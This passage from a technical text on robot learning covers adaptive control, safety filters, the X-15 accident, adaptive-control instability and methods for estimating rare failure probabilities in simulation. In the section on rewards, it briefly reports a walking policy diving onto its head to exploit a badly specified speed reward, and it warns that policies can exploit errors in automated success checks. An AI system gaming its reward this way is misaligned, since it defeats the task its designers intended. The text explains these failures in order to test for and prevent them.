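| Forward, office | Stepping rhythm | 0.30 m/s | 38 | 30 min |
| Forward, cobblestones | Joint angles | 0.25 m/s | 19 | 19 min |
| Forward, cobblestones | Stepping rhythm | 0.33 m/s | 39 | 17 min |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Joint angles | Did not learn | 6 | 25 min |
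| Any direction, cobblestones | Stepping rhythm | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways | 43 | 33 min |

In simulation, the policies with the stepping rhythm never fell during training. On the robot they fell most often, partly because the rhythm kept triggering safety limits on the joints. A simulator can therefore mispredict how dangerous learning will be, as well as how good the finished policy is.

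### Updating a model used for control

A conventional drone controller calculates the thrust it needs from a model of the forces on the drone. Wind adds a force that the model lacks. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, estimated this force as

$$\hat f=\phi(x)\,\hat a$$

where $\phi$ is a neural network that receives the drone's motion $x$, and $\hat a$ is a short list of coefficients that depend on the wind. They trained $\phi$ on 12 minutes of real flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds up to 22 km/h. During later flights the network stays fixed, and the drone's small onboard computer updates only the coefficients, 50 times a second:

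$$\dot{\hat a}=-\lambda\hat a-P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)+P\phi^{\top}s$$

The first term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero. The second adjusts them to reduce the difference between the predicted force and the measured force $y$, and the third adjusts them in response to the tracking error $s$. The matrices $P$ and $R$ set the size of the corrections and allow for noise. If the model predicts a sideways force of 2 N and the drone measures 3 N, the coefficients change until the prediction matches the measurement, and the controller tilts the drone further to cancel the force.

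In wind of 43.6 km/h, about twice the highest speed in the training data, the drone's average position error on a figure-eight course was 8.7 cm, compared with 21.6 cm for a conventional controller and 10.1 cm for the best of the established adaptive methods. Replacing the learned network with constants raised the error to 11.2 cm, so fast updating accounted for much of the improvement over the conventional controller, and the network contributed a smaller part. A network trained on a different drone did almost as well as the original, with an error of 9.4 cm.

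This kind of learning needs no reward. The drone only has to compare predicted and measured forces, so every second of flight provides useful data, whether or not the drone is doing its task well.

### Updating the simulator

The third approach uses the robot's data to correct a simulator and trains the policy there while the robot keeps working. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does this for quadrotors. Like Kaufmann and colleagues' racing-drone simulator, the system adds a learned residual to the simulated acceleration, but it refits this residual every three seconds, using the last two to five seconds of flight data. Every five seconds, it retrains the policy on ten simulated drones for about 1.5 seconds and sends the new weights to the controller.

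The retraining is this fast because the simulator is *differentiable*, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in each network weight would alter the simulated flight. It can then adjust all the weights in the direction that increases the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate this direction from many noisy trials.

Pan and colleagues report hovering errors up to 81% and 55% lower than those of two adaptive controllers, but they measured these in a separate, more realistic simulator. Under a constant disturbance of 2 m/s² along each axis, their method had an average error of 10.5 cm, compared with 55.2 cm and 23.1 cm for the other two. The second controller had trained only with disturbances up to 1 m/s². On a circular course without any disturbance, it was more accurate than the new method, with an error of 5.8 cm against 16.7 cm.

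A real drone carrying a stand that raised its weight from 190 to 260 g learned to hover beside a fan after two or three updates, which took 10 to 15 seconds. A motion-capture system measured its position, and a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card ran the training. A drone outdoors would have to use less accurate measurements and a smaller computer. A walking robot would also need a differentiable model of contact, where a small change can have an abrupt effect.

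### Fleets that share experience

Manipulation robots learn more slowly because each attempt takes longer and someone often has to reset the scene. A fleet can collect attempts in parallel. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that shared one policy. People first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections, then only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

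When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, typically keeps the ten closest matches, and trains the policy more often on the actions that followed them. If one robot drops a phone at the edge of its box, the system trains the policy more on what other robots did successfully from nearly the same position.

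With 96 robots, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 95 to 118 of 120 trials. The 95% interval for the final rate is about 94% to 99.8%. Success rates across the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. All trials used two robots that had not supplied training data, so the policy did not depend on the quirks of particular machines. The initial training used human demonstrations, so the result is evidence for learning on robots but not for transfer from simulation.

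*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning with 16 two-armed robots and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. Some, such as brewing tea, took three to five minutes. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and a critic estimated which earlier actions had made success more likely. This lets the policy learn from the useful parts of a failed attempt, whereas the 96-robot system imitates only successful ones.

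### What can go wrong during learning

*Exploration* can cause the failures that learning is supposed to prevent. A robot has to try different actions to find out which are better, and some will be worse. Bohlinger and colleagues' 12 kg robot could fall 43 times in half an hour without ending the experiment. A full-size humanoid might break or injure someone in a single fall. Smith and colleagues reduced the danger by limiting each joint to a small range around a crouched pose. The restriction also helped learning, since a simulated robot with unrestricted joints made no progress.

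A policy trained only on recent data can also forget skills that the robot hasn't needed lately. Pan and colleagues deliberately fit the policy to the current conditions, and when a simulated wind reversed direction, the policy needed about two updates, or ten seconds, to recover. That delay may be acceptable for a hovering drone but not for a robot that reaches a staircase after a week on flat floors. Wang, Li and colleagues mix old data with new to reduce forgetting.

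Rewards are hard to measure outside a laboratory. Smith and colleagues first rewarded speed along the robot's forward axis. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because that axis then pointed downwards and a fast fall counted as moving forward quickly. They corrected this by measuring speed parallel to the ground. Outdoors, their speed estimate was also consistently too low. Bohlinger and colleagues had a similar problem because their robot had no foot sensors, and its speed estimate assumed that all four feet were always on the ground.

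For manipulation, a person or a program has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents first built automatic procedures, with human feedback, for resetting the scene and checking the result. They then improved robot policies until the policies succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as cutting a zip tie. Any error in the check becomes an error in the reward, which the policy may learn to exploit just as it exploits errors in a simulator.

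Rare catastrophes provide almost no data. Suppose a delivery robot discovers a shortcut that saves ten seconds but makes it fall down a staircase once in 10,000 trips. Over 1,000 trips, it has a 90% chance of never falling. If it doesn't fall, its data includes only the time saved, so learning reinforces the shortcut. A fleet encounters rare events sooner. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours would take a single robot more than a year to encounter on average, but 96 robots working around the clock would encounter one about every four days, though by then every robot may have the same dangerous behavior.

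Even a perfect record on ordinary tasks provides little evidence about such events. *RL-100* (2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight manipulation tasks and concludes that the system meets deployment-level requirements. A system that fails once in 500 attempts on average would still have about a 13% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure.

### Safety filters and fallback controllers

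A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter uses a *safe set* $\mathcal{S}$, which contains the states from which some known controller can still avoid failure. If the policy proposes action $a_\pi$ in state $s$, the filter chooses

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\|a'-a_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat f(s,a')\in\mathcal{S}$$

where $\hat f$ is a model that predicts the next state. A safe action passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the robot carries out the closest action that keeps it inside the set.

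For a wheeled robot approaching a wall at speed $v$, the safe set contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$, where $b$ is the robot's maximum braking deceleration. At 2 m/s with $b = 4$ m/s², the robot needs half a metre. The policy may try any speed or route that leaves at least the stopping distance, but the filter brakes if the next action would leave less.

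If the floor is wet and the real braking limit $b$ is 2 m/s², the robot needs a full metre to stop. The filter starts braking half a metre from the wall, so the robot hits it at 1.4 m/s, even though every action was safe according to the model. Learning $b$ on the robot does not fully solve the problem, because after a week on dry floors, the learned value would be too high for the first wet one. Engineers can assume the lowest plausible value everywhere, but then the robot has to slow down even where the grip is good.

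A *fallback controller* is a simpler controller that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, and it must do so while recovery is still possible. A wheeled robot can usually brake to a stop, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so its fallback must include the steps needed to regain balance. Smith and colleagues' system ended an attempt when the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy then stood it up again. This works for a small robot on a lawn because the fall does little harm.

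Filters also affect learning. The joint limits in Bohlinger and colleagues' experiments protected the robot but caused many unnecessary falls and interruptions. If a filter replaces an action, the training data must contain the action the robot carried out. Otherwise, the critic will be trained to associate the filter's good result with the unsafe action the policy proposed.

### The X-15 accident

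Engineers worked with controllers that change during operation long before neural networks were common in robotics. The X-15 was a US rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its *gain*, the strength of its response to an error. It kept the gain as high as possible and reduced it when the control surfaces began to oscillate.

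On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment interfered with the control system during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. The pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument and turned the aircraft further off, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin in a steep dive, but the controller began to oscillate and did not reduce its gain enough as the air grew denser. The pitching motion grew until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

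The accident investigation concluded that the pilot lost control because he was distracted, misread the instrument and possibly had vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and increased his workload. The adaptive controller's oscillation prevented a recovery after the spin had ended, although the controller did not start this sequence. Normal flights had given little evidence about how it would behave in such a dive.

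### Why adaptation can become unstable

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that adaptive controllers with a proof of stability could fail because of small errors in the assumed model. Their best-known example assumes that the system to be controlled behaves like $2/(s+1)$, in the standard notation for linear systems, where $s$ is the Laplace variable. The true system also contains a fast component, such as a motor might add:

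$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

With feedback gain $k$, the assumed system is stable however large $k$ becomes. The true system is stable only if

$$31\times 259>229+458k$$

which means that $k$ must stay below about 17. Above this value, the fast component delays each correction so much that it reinforces the error.

A typical adaptive rule changes the gain in proportion to the tracking error $e$ times the output $y$. Suppose the output should be constant, but a disturbance makes it oscillate by $n$ around the correct value $y_0$. The error is then $n$, and the average change in the gain is proportional to

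$$\overline{e\,y}=\overline{n\,(y_0+n)}=\overline{n^2}$$

because $n$ averages to zero. The square is never negative, so the gain keeps rising even though the average output is already correct. In simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance were enough to push the gain past its limit after a long period of apparently normal operation.

Other researchers responded by analysing the failure and changing the update rules. In *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983), a reply to an earlier version of the work, Åström stressed that the controller could identify the right parameters only if the commands varied enough at frequencies where the model was accurate. Ioannou and Kokotović studied *leakage*, which continually pulls the parameters back towards a chosen value. Another remedy stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the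 expected noise, and a third, *projection*, keeps the parameters within fixed limits. In this example, a limit of $k \le 15$ would prevent the instability, but engineers can choose that limit only if they know roughly what the model leaves out.

The term $-\lambda\hat a$ in O'Connell and colleagues' update is a form of leakage, and their stability proof allows for imperfect learning. They updated only a few coefficients, partly because changing a whole network in flight could produce unpredictable outputs and make the drone unstable. No comparable proof covers the policies that Smith, Bohlinger and their colleagues trained, in which every weight can change.

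### Testing a policy that keeps changing

Updating the robot's weights changes its policy, so earlier test results apply only to the extent that the old and new policies behave alike. An update can improve average performance while making one rare situation much more dangerous. The simulation lemma's bound on the difference in failure probability also applies here if we replace the simulator's error with $\delta$, the largest total variation distance between the two policies' actions in any situation. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the two failure probabilities can differ by up to 63 percentage points. The actual change will usually be far smaller, but the old tests alone cannot show this.

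*Bounded updates* limit how far the policy can change. Wang, Li and colleagues' method aims for a policy of the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose two actions are equally likely at first and their predicted returns differ by 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the better action's probability rises to 52%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ to 73%. A large $\lambda$ therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one. But small changes add up if each update starts from the policy produced by the last, and near the edge of a stair even a small change in an action can cause a fall.

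*Retesting* provides direct evidence but takes time. The fleet study used 120 trials for each policy, which would take two hours at one minute per trial. Pan and colleagues' system would update its policy 1,440 times in that time, so nobody could test each version before use. Engineers would instead have to test the whole learning process, including how it behaves after sensor faults and sudden changes in conditions.

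With *frozen releases*, the robots collect data while their policy weights stay fixed, and engineers train a new version elsewhere. They test it, install it on a few robots and then on the rest, and keep the old version in case of problems. Some regulators can approve a plan for such updates in advance. The robots adapt more slowly, but every installed version has its own test record.

Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, and the same bias arises when researchers report only their best policy. Suppose a release requires at least 114 successes in 120 trials, or 95%. A version with a true success rate of only 90% passes about 4% of the time. If engineers test 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 54%, so a version that passes needs a second set of trials.

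## Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes in simulation

A hundred or so release trials can show that a new policy version has become worse at its ordinary tasks, but they are far too few to estimate the rate of a fall that happens once in a million runs. A simulator can run millions of trials without damaging a robot, but very rare failures may still take too long to find by chance. Engineers therefore use statistical methods that concentrate the simulated trials on dangerous conditions.

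### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

A search for failures, which engineers call *falsification*, succeeds when it finds one set of conditions that makes the robot fall. Engineers can study that fall and fix its cause, but one example does not show whether such falls happen once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions that cause a fall.

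The *failure probability* is an average over a stated distribution of conditions:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, meaning everything that varies by chance from run to run, such as friction, load and the timing of a push. $P$ gives the probability of each scenario, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Engineers have to define failure precisely, for example as the robot's body touching the ground within ten minutes.

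The result depends heavily on $P$. Suppose a delivery robot falls on one trip in 10,000 when the pavement is dry and on one in 100 when it is icy. It falls about once in 5,000 trips if 1% of trips are icy, and about once in 900 if 10% are. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) therefore models a driverless car's accident risk separately for fast and slow driving, and for intersections and the roads between them. It uses recorded traffic to estimate how often a car moves from one condition to another.

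### What failure-free runs can show

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*RL-100* reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, which therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million requires three million failure-free runs. If one of $n$ runs fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

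*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this calculation to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

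The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, so the cars' software must not change and the test miles must resemble the miles that customers will drive. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as exactly known. They call 275 million miles a lower bound because the test allows no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without causing a death, and a fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Less severe outcomes take much less driving to test. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

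### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let $Q$ be the distribution used for the simulated runs, known as the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p=\int f(x)\,P(x)\,dx=\int f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)\,dx$$

We can therefore draw $n$ scenarios from $Q$, give each one the weight $w=P/Q$ and average the results:

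$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,f(x_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average if $Q$ can produce every scenario in which a failure is possible.

Suppose one trip in 10,000 is icy and the robot falls on half of the icy trips, so the probability of a fall, $p$, is 0.00005. Out of 1,000 ordinary simulated trips, probably none would be icy. If the proposal distribution makes half the trips icy, each icy trip gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 1,000 trips then end in a fall, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005. Its standard error is about 5.5% of the true value. Direct testing would need about 6.7 million trips to get the same standard error.

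Suppose the robot also trips over a loose cable on one trip in 1,000. The true failure probability is then 0.00105, but the engineers thought only of ice, and their proposal includes a cable in one run in a million. A study of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of containing no cable, in which case it again gives 0.00005 with a standard error of about 5.5%, although the true value is 21 times that. The standard error doesn't reflect the missing cable failures because it is calculated from the same runs. In the rare study that does include a cable, that run has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimated probability to about 1. These rare overestimates make the average over all possible studies correct, even though nearly every study gives an estimate that is far too low.

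Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights with a *defensive mixture*, which draws a fixed share of the runs from the original distribution $P$. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and a cable appears in about one run in 2,000. A study of 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of including one. However, this mixture finds unsuspected failures only half as fast as direct testing.

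### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* breaks a rare failure down into a series of more common events. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate the risk that earthquakes pose to tall buildings and bridges, as Zuev (2015) explains in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. For a walking robot, failure might mean that the body tilts by more than 60 degrees. The robot can reach 60 degrees only by first passing smaller angles, so

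$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6\mid F_5)$$

where $F_1$ to $F_5$ are the events that the tilt exceeds a series of increasing thresholds, and $F_6$ is the failure itself. The program finds the thresholds as it goes:

1. It simulates 1,000 scenarios drawn from $P$ and records the largest tilt in each.
2. It sets the first threshold so that 100 runs exceed it, perhaps at 12 degrees. The probability of exceeding this threshold is then about 0.1.
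3. It makes small random changes to these 100 scenarios, such as a little less friction or a slightly later push. It favours changes that are probable under $P$ and rejects any that bring the tilt back below 12 degrees. This produces 900 more samples, for a total of 1,000.
4. It sets the next threshold so that 100 of these samples exceed it, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches 60 degrees.

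Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of one in a million. The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each of the other five takes 900, for a total of 5,500.

For direct testing with $N$ runs, the standard error relative to the true probability is

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $N=1{,}000$, $\delta^2$ is 0.009 for each stage. If the samples were independent, the six values would sum to 0.054, and the relative error would be the square root of that, 23%. Direct testing would need about 18 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability this precisely.

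However, the samples are not independent, because the program creates each new scenario by slightly changing an earlier one. If this correlation tripled $\delta^2$, the 5,500 runs would be worth about 6 million direct runs instead of 18 million. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), the original Metropolis algorithm, a standard method for changing the scenarios, produces very highly correlated samples when there are many random inputs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a variant of subset simulation that uses importance sampling to generate the samples for each stage.

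### Why the search needs a measure of closeness

Subset simulation needs a graded measure of how close each run came to failure. If the simulator reports only whether the robot fell, all of the first 1,000 runs will probably have the same result, so the program cannot pick out the 100 most dangerous ones.

The measure also has to suit the failure. Body tilt gives warning of a slip but not of a battery failure, since the robot may walk upright until the power cuts out. A program that follows tilt would concentrate on slippery ground and could miss battery failures.

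A sensible measure of danger can still mislead if a system behaves inconsistently. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test but fail an easier one of the same kind. For such a system, the runs that look most dangerous may not lead to the failures.

### Searching for the most likely failure

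*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable way for a system to fail. The learning program controls the system's surroundings. At each step it chooses disturbances, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement. The simulator then returns the probability of those disturbances and whether the system failed. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the program treats the simulator as a black box, so engineers don't need to give it the equations inside. Among all runs that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest

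$$\sum_t \log P(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state at that time.

Suppose the strength of each gust of wind follows a normal distribution, and a drone crashes after either one gust of four standard deviations or three gusts of two standard deviations each. Each gust lowers the logarithm of the probability density by half the square of its strength in standard deviations, so the single gust lowers it by 8 and the three gusts lower it by 6 in total. The search therefore selects the three moderate gusts, which are about seven times as likely.

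A run without a failure gets a penalty that depends on how far the system was from failing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), this penalty is the miss distance. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without such guidance, the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems with very rare rewards. It found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian without measuring the distance between them, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

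Engineers have used adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the search found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X developers. A second search looked for cases where ACAS X did worse than the existing system, TCAS, and the comparison made the researchers more confident that ACAS X would be safer. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

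The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure probability. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion, a thousand other paths with a tenth of that probability each would together be 100 times as likely. Some failures may be unavoidable. Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn that many test methods create situations in which no vehicle with the same brakes could avoid a crash, such as another car suddenly cutting across the road. These crashes count towards the total accident risk, but they don't show that the policy made a mistake.

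### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied policies that fail too rarely to provide useful examples of failure. They trained a humanoid to stand in the MuJoCo simulator, and after about 300,000 training runs it fell once in 110,000 runs. Finding a fall with 95% confidence by direct testing would have taken more runs than the training did.

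Earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often, and the training program had recorded those falls. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a network that predicts the chance of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting conditions $x$. To search for a failure, their program draws many possible starting conditions, runs the policy from those with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. They tested the same method on a simulated racing car, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and a failure is a collision with a wall.

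The program estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. It draws starts from a proposal distribution proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $P(x)$ is the normal probability of start $x$ and $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from that start. The square root appears because chance still affects the outcome after the start is fixed. For example, if one start always fails and an equally common one fails 1% of the time, the program draws the first ten times as often, not a hundred times.

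| Task | Method | Standing humanoid | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Direct testing | 110,000 runs | 1,000 runs |
| Find one failure | Guided testing | 33 runs | 5 runs |
| Estimate the failure probability | Direct testing | 510,000 runs | 11,000 runs |
| Estimate the failure probability | Guided testing | 15,000 runs | 750 runs |

The search figures are medians over five policies. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of cases. Guidance reduced the simulation needed to find a humanoid fall by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the simulation needed to estimate the probability of a fall by a factor of only 34. The reduction is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure.

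The method also helped choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After 500,000 direct test runs, 36 of them had never failed, so direct testing could not rank those 36. The policy chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by direct testing.

This approach depends on the weaker policies failing in similar ways to the final one. If late training introduces a new kind of fall, the network has no examples of it and may give the dangerous starts a low predicted risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct tests in parallel and using the direct estimate if several of those tests end in failure. This at most doubles the number of runs, but a small number of direct tests would probably also miss a very rare new fall.

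### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to a driverless car in traffic. The surrounding cars usually drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden lane change, with a probability learned by a neural network. The program then weights each crash by how likely the same moves would be in ordinary traffic.

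In a related task, the traffic had to cause as many crashes as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on it because crashes are so rare. Feng and colleagues removed the time steps when no crash was near, which made up 99.3% of the total, and trained on the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes.

Feng and colleagues report that their method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In the basic experiment, a car drove 400 metres on a simulated two-lane highway. Direct testing needed 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs and in about 0.16 per million ordinary runs, so each accelerated crash counted on average as about 1/20,000 of an ordinary crash. The comparison leaves out the effort of training the traffic, but they could reuse the trained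 traffic to test a second driving system, again with about 1,000 times fewer runs.

An earlier way of training the traffic gave an estimate that was too low because it collected training data with the same driving behaviour that it was improving. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting data with a separate, unchanging behaviour. They could detect the error because they had hundreds of millions of direct runs for comparison, which engineers will not have for a much rarer failure.

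The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it, so the car's motion was real but the traffic's behaviour still came from the simulator. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the result of direct testing in the same simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulated ones, the estimated crash rate will be wrong however many runs the team does.

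### Generating varied failures

A search that keeps finding the same kind of crash doesn't show engineers the other kinds. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sensor errors that cause a simulated car to hit another at an intersection. Training starts with random errors. In each round, the model learns from the runs in which the two cars came closest, then generates new errors that bring them closer.

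Wang and colleagues also spent three weeks running direct simulations on a computer cluster to compare the generated crashes with those found by direct simulation. When the other car came from the same road as the tested car, 707.2 million runs produced only 1,028 collisions. The table compares the diffusion model with the *cross-entropy method*, which here repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the most dangerous samples. Coverage, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the variety among the directly simulated crashes the diffusion model reproduced.

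| Other car's road | Collisions per million direct runs | Collision rate, diffusion model | Collision rate, cross-entropy method | Diffusion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same road | 1.45 | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Opposite | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 |
| Left | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 |
| Right | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 |

The diffusion model was most useful for the rarest collisions, which took too many forms for a single normal distribution to represent. It still missed much of that variety when a car came from the left. These percentages measure how efficiently the model generates crashes, not how often a car would crash. To estimate that probability, engineers would also need to calculate the weights, which requires knowing how likely the model was to generate each sample.

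### Certifying a set of starting conditions

Dietrich and colleagues estimate failure probabilities for a *viable initial set*, the set of starting conditions from which a controller is supposed to succeed. Engineers often calculate this set with a simplified model, then check it in a more detailed simulator. In one example, a car with adaptive cruise control had to avoid hitting the car ahead. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the detailed simulation allowed only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the supposedly safe starts led to a collision, most of them near the edge of the set.

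The method first looks for the dangerous region and then samples it more often. It also gives an upper limit that holds with confidence $1-\beta$ for a finite number of runs $N$:

$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,w_{\max}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the measured variance of the weighted results and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. For a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights, a million runs with importance sampling gave a limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from direct testing. Both were close to the true value of about 0.0137, so importance sampling improved the limit only slightly.

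The formula is much less useful for failures rarer than those in this test, which happened about once in 73 runs. Its last term alone is at least $8.6/N$ at 95% confidence, because $w_{\max}$ cannot be less than 1. Certifying a failure probability of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million runs, even with a perfect proposal. Direct testing with no failures gives a limit of $3/N$, so it would take 3 million. Importance sampling can produce a precise estimate from far fewer runs, but a guarantee that doesn't rely on the proposal having found every failure requires many more.

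### What perfect sampling leaves open

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, separate the errors in a simulated failure probability:

$$p_{\text{real}}\le\hat p+E_{\text{sampling}}+E_{\text{system}}+E_{\text{environment}}$$

A simulator's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe has three sources of error: the finite number of runs, differences between the simulated and the real robot, and differences between the simulated and the real surroundings. Importance sampling and subset simulation reduce only the error from the finite number of runs.

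The scenario distribution is part of the simulated surroundings. If ice is ten times as common as engineers assumed, the robot in the earlier example falls on ice ten times as often. Once they know the true frequency, they can correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, without new runs. They cannot do this for an event that the simulator leaves out. If simulated children cannot climb onto the robot, no choice of proposal will produce that event, and its estimated probability will be zero.

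Errors in the simulated robot can be just as serious. As the bound on failure probabilities showed, even tiny errors at each step can add up over a long run to more than a one-in-a-million estimate. Real trials can correct some of these errors, but there are too few trials to measure such a small probability directly.

### Formal verification

*Formal verification* proves mathematically, without sampling, that a system cannot fail under any condition in a stated set. Suppose a wheeled robot never drives faster than 2 m/s and always brakes at between 3 and 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is then at most 0.67 m. If it brakes as soon as a wall is 0.7 m away, it cannot hit the wall in this model, however unusual the combination of speed and braking.

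A proof covers every case within its assumptions, however rare, and doesn't require a scenario distribution. However, it doesn't show how often those assumptions fail. For example, a proof that assumes braking of at least 3 m/s² no longer applies if a wet floor reduces braking below that value.

For complex robots, one common approach is to calculate a *reachable set*, which contains every state the robot could reach. If this set contains no failure, the robot is safe in the model. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so engineers use a larger, simpler one. This larger set may include falls that could never happen, and then the proof fails even though the robot is safe. He et al. consider complete proofs impractical for robots that use large neural networks in varied surroundings, because the calculations take too long and the results are too cautious.

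One proposal is to verify the scenarios that are simple enough and sample the rest. If a proof covers 99% of scenarios by probability, the remaining 1% can have a failure rate of one in 10,000 while the total failure probability stays at one in a million. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes 30,000 failure-free runs drawn from that 1%, compared with three million drawn from all scenarios. This reduction requires engineers to know how often the unverified scenarios occur, and both the proof and the runs describe the model rather than the real robot.

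## Using real trials to correct simulated failure rates

Engineers can check a simulated failure rate with a *paired evaluation*, in which they repeat some of the simulated runs on the physical robot, using the same policy and starting conditions. The differences in outcome measure the simulator's error, and engineers can use them to correct the estimated failure rate.

### Comparing simulated and real scores

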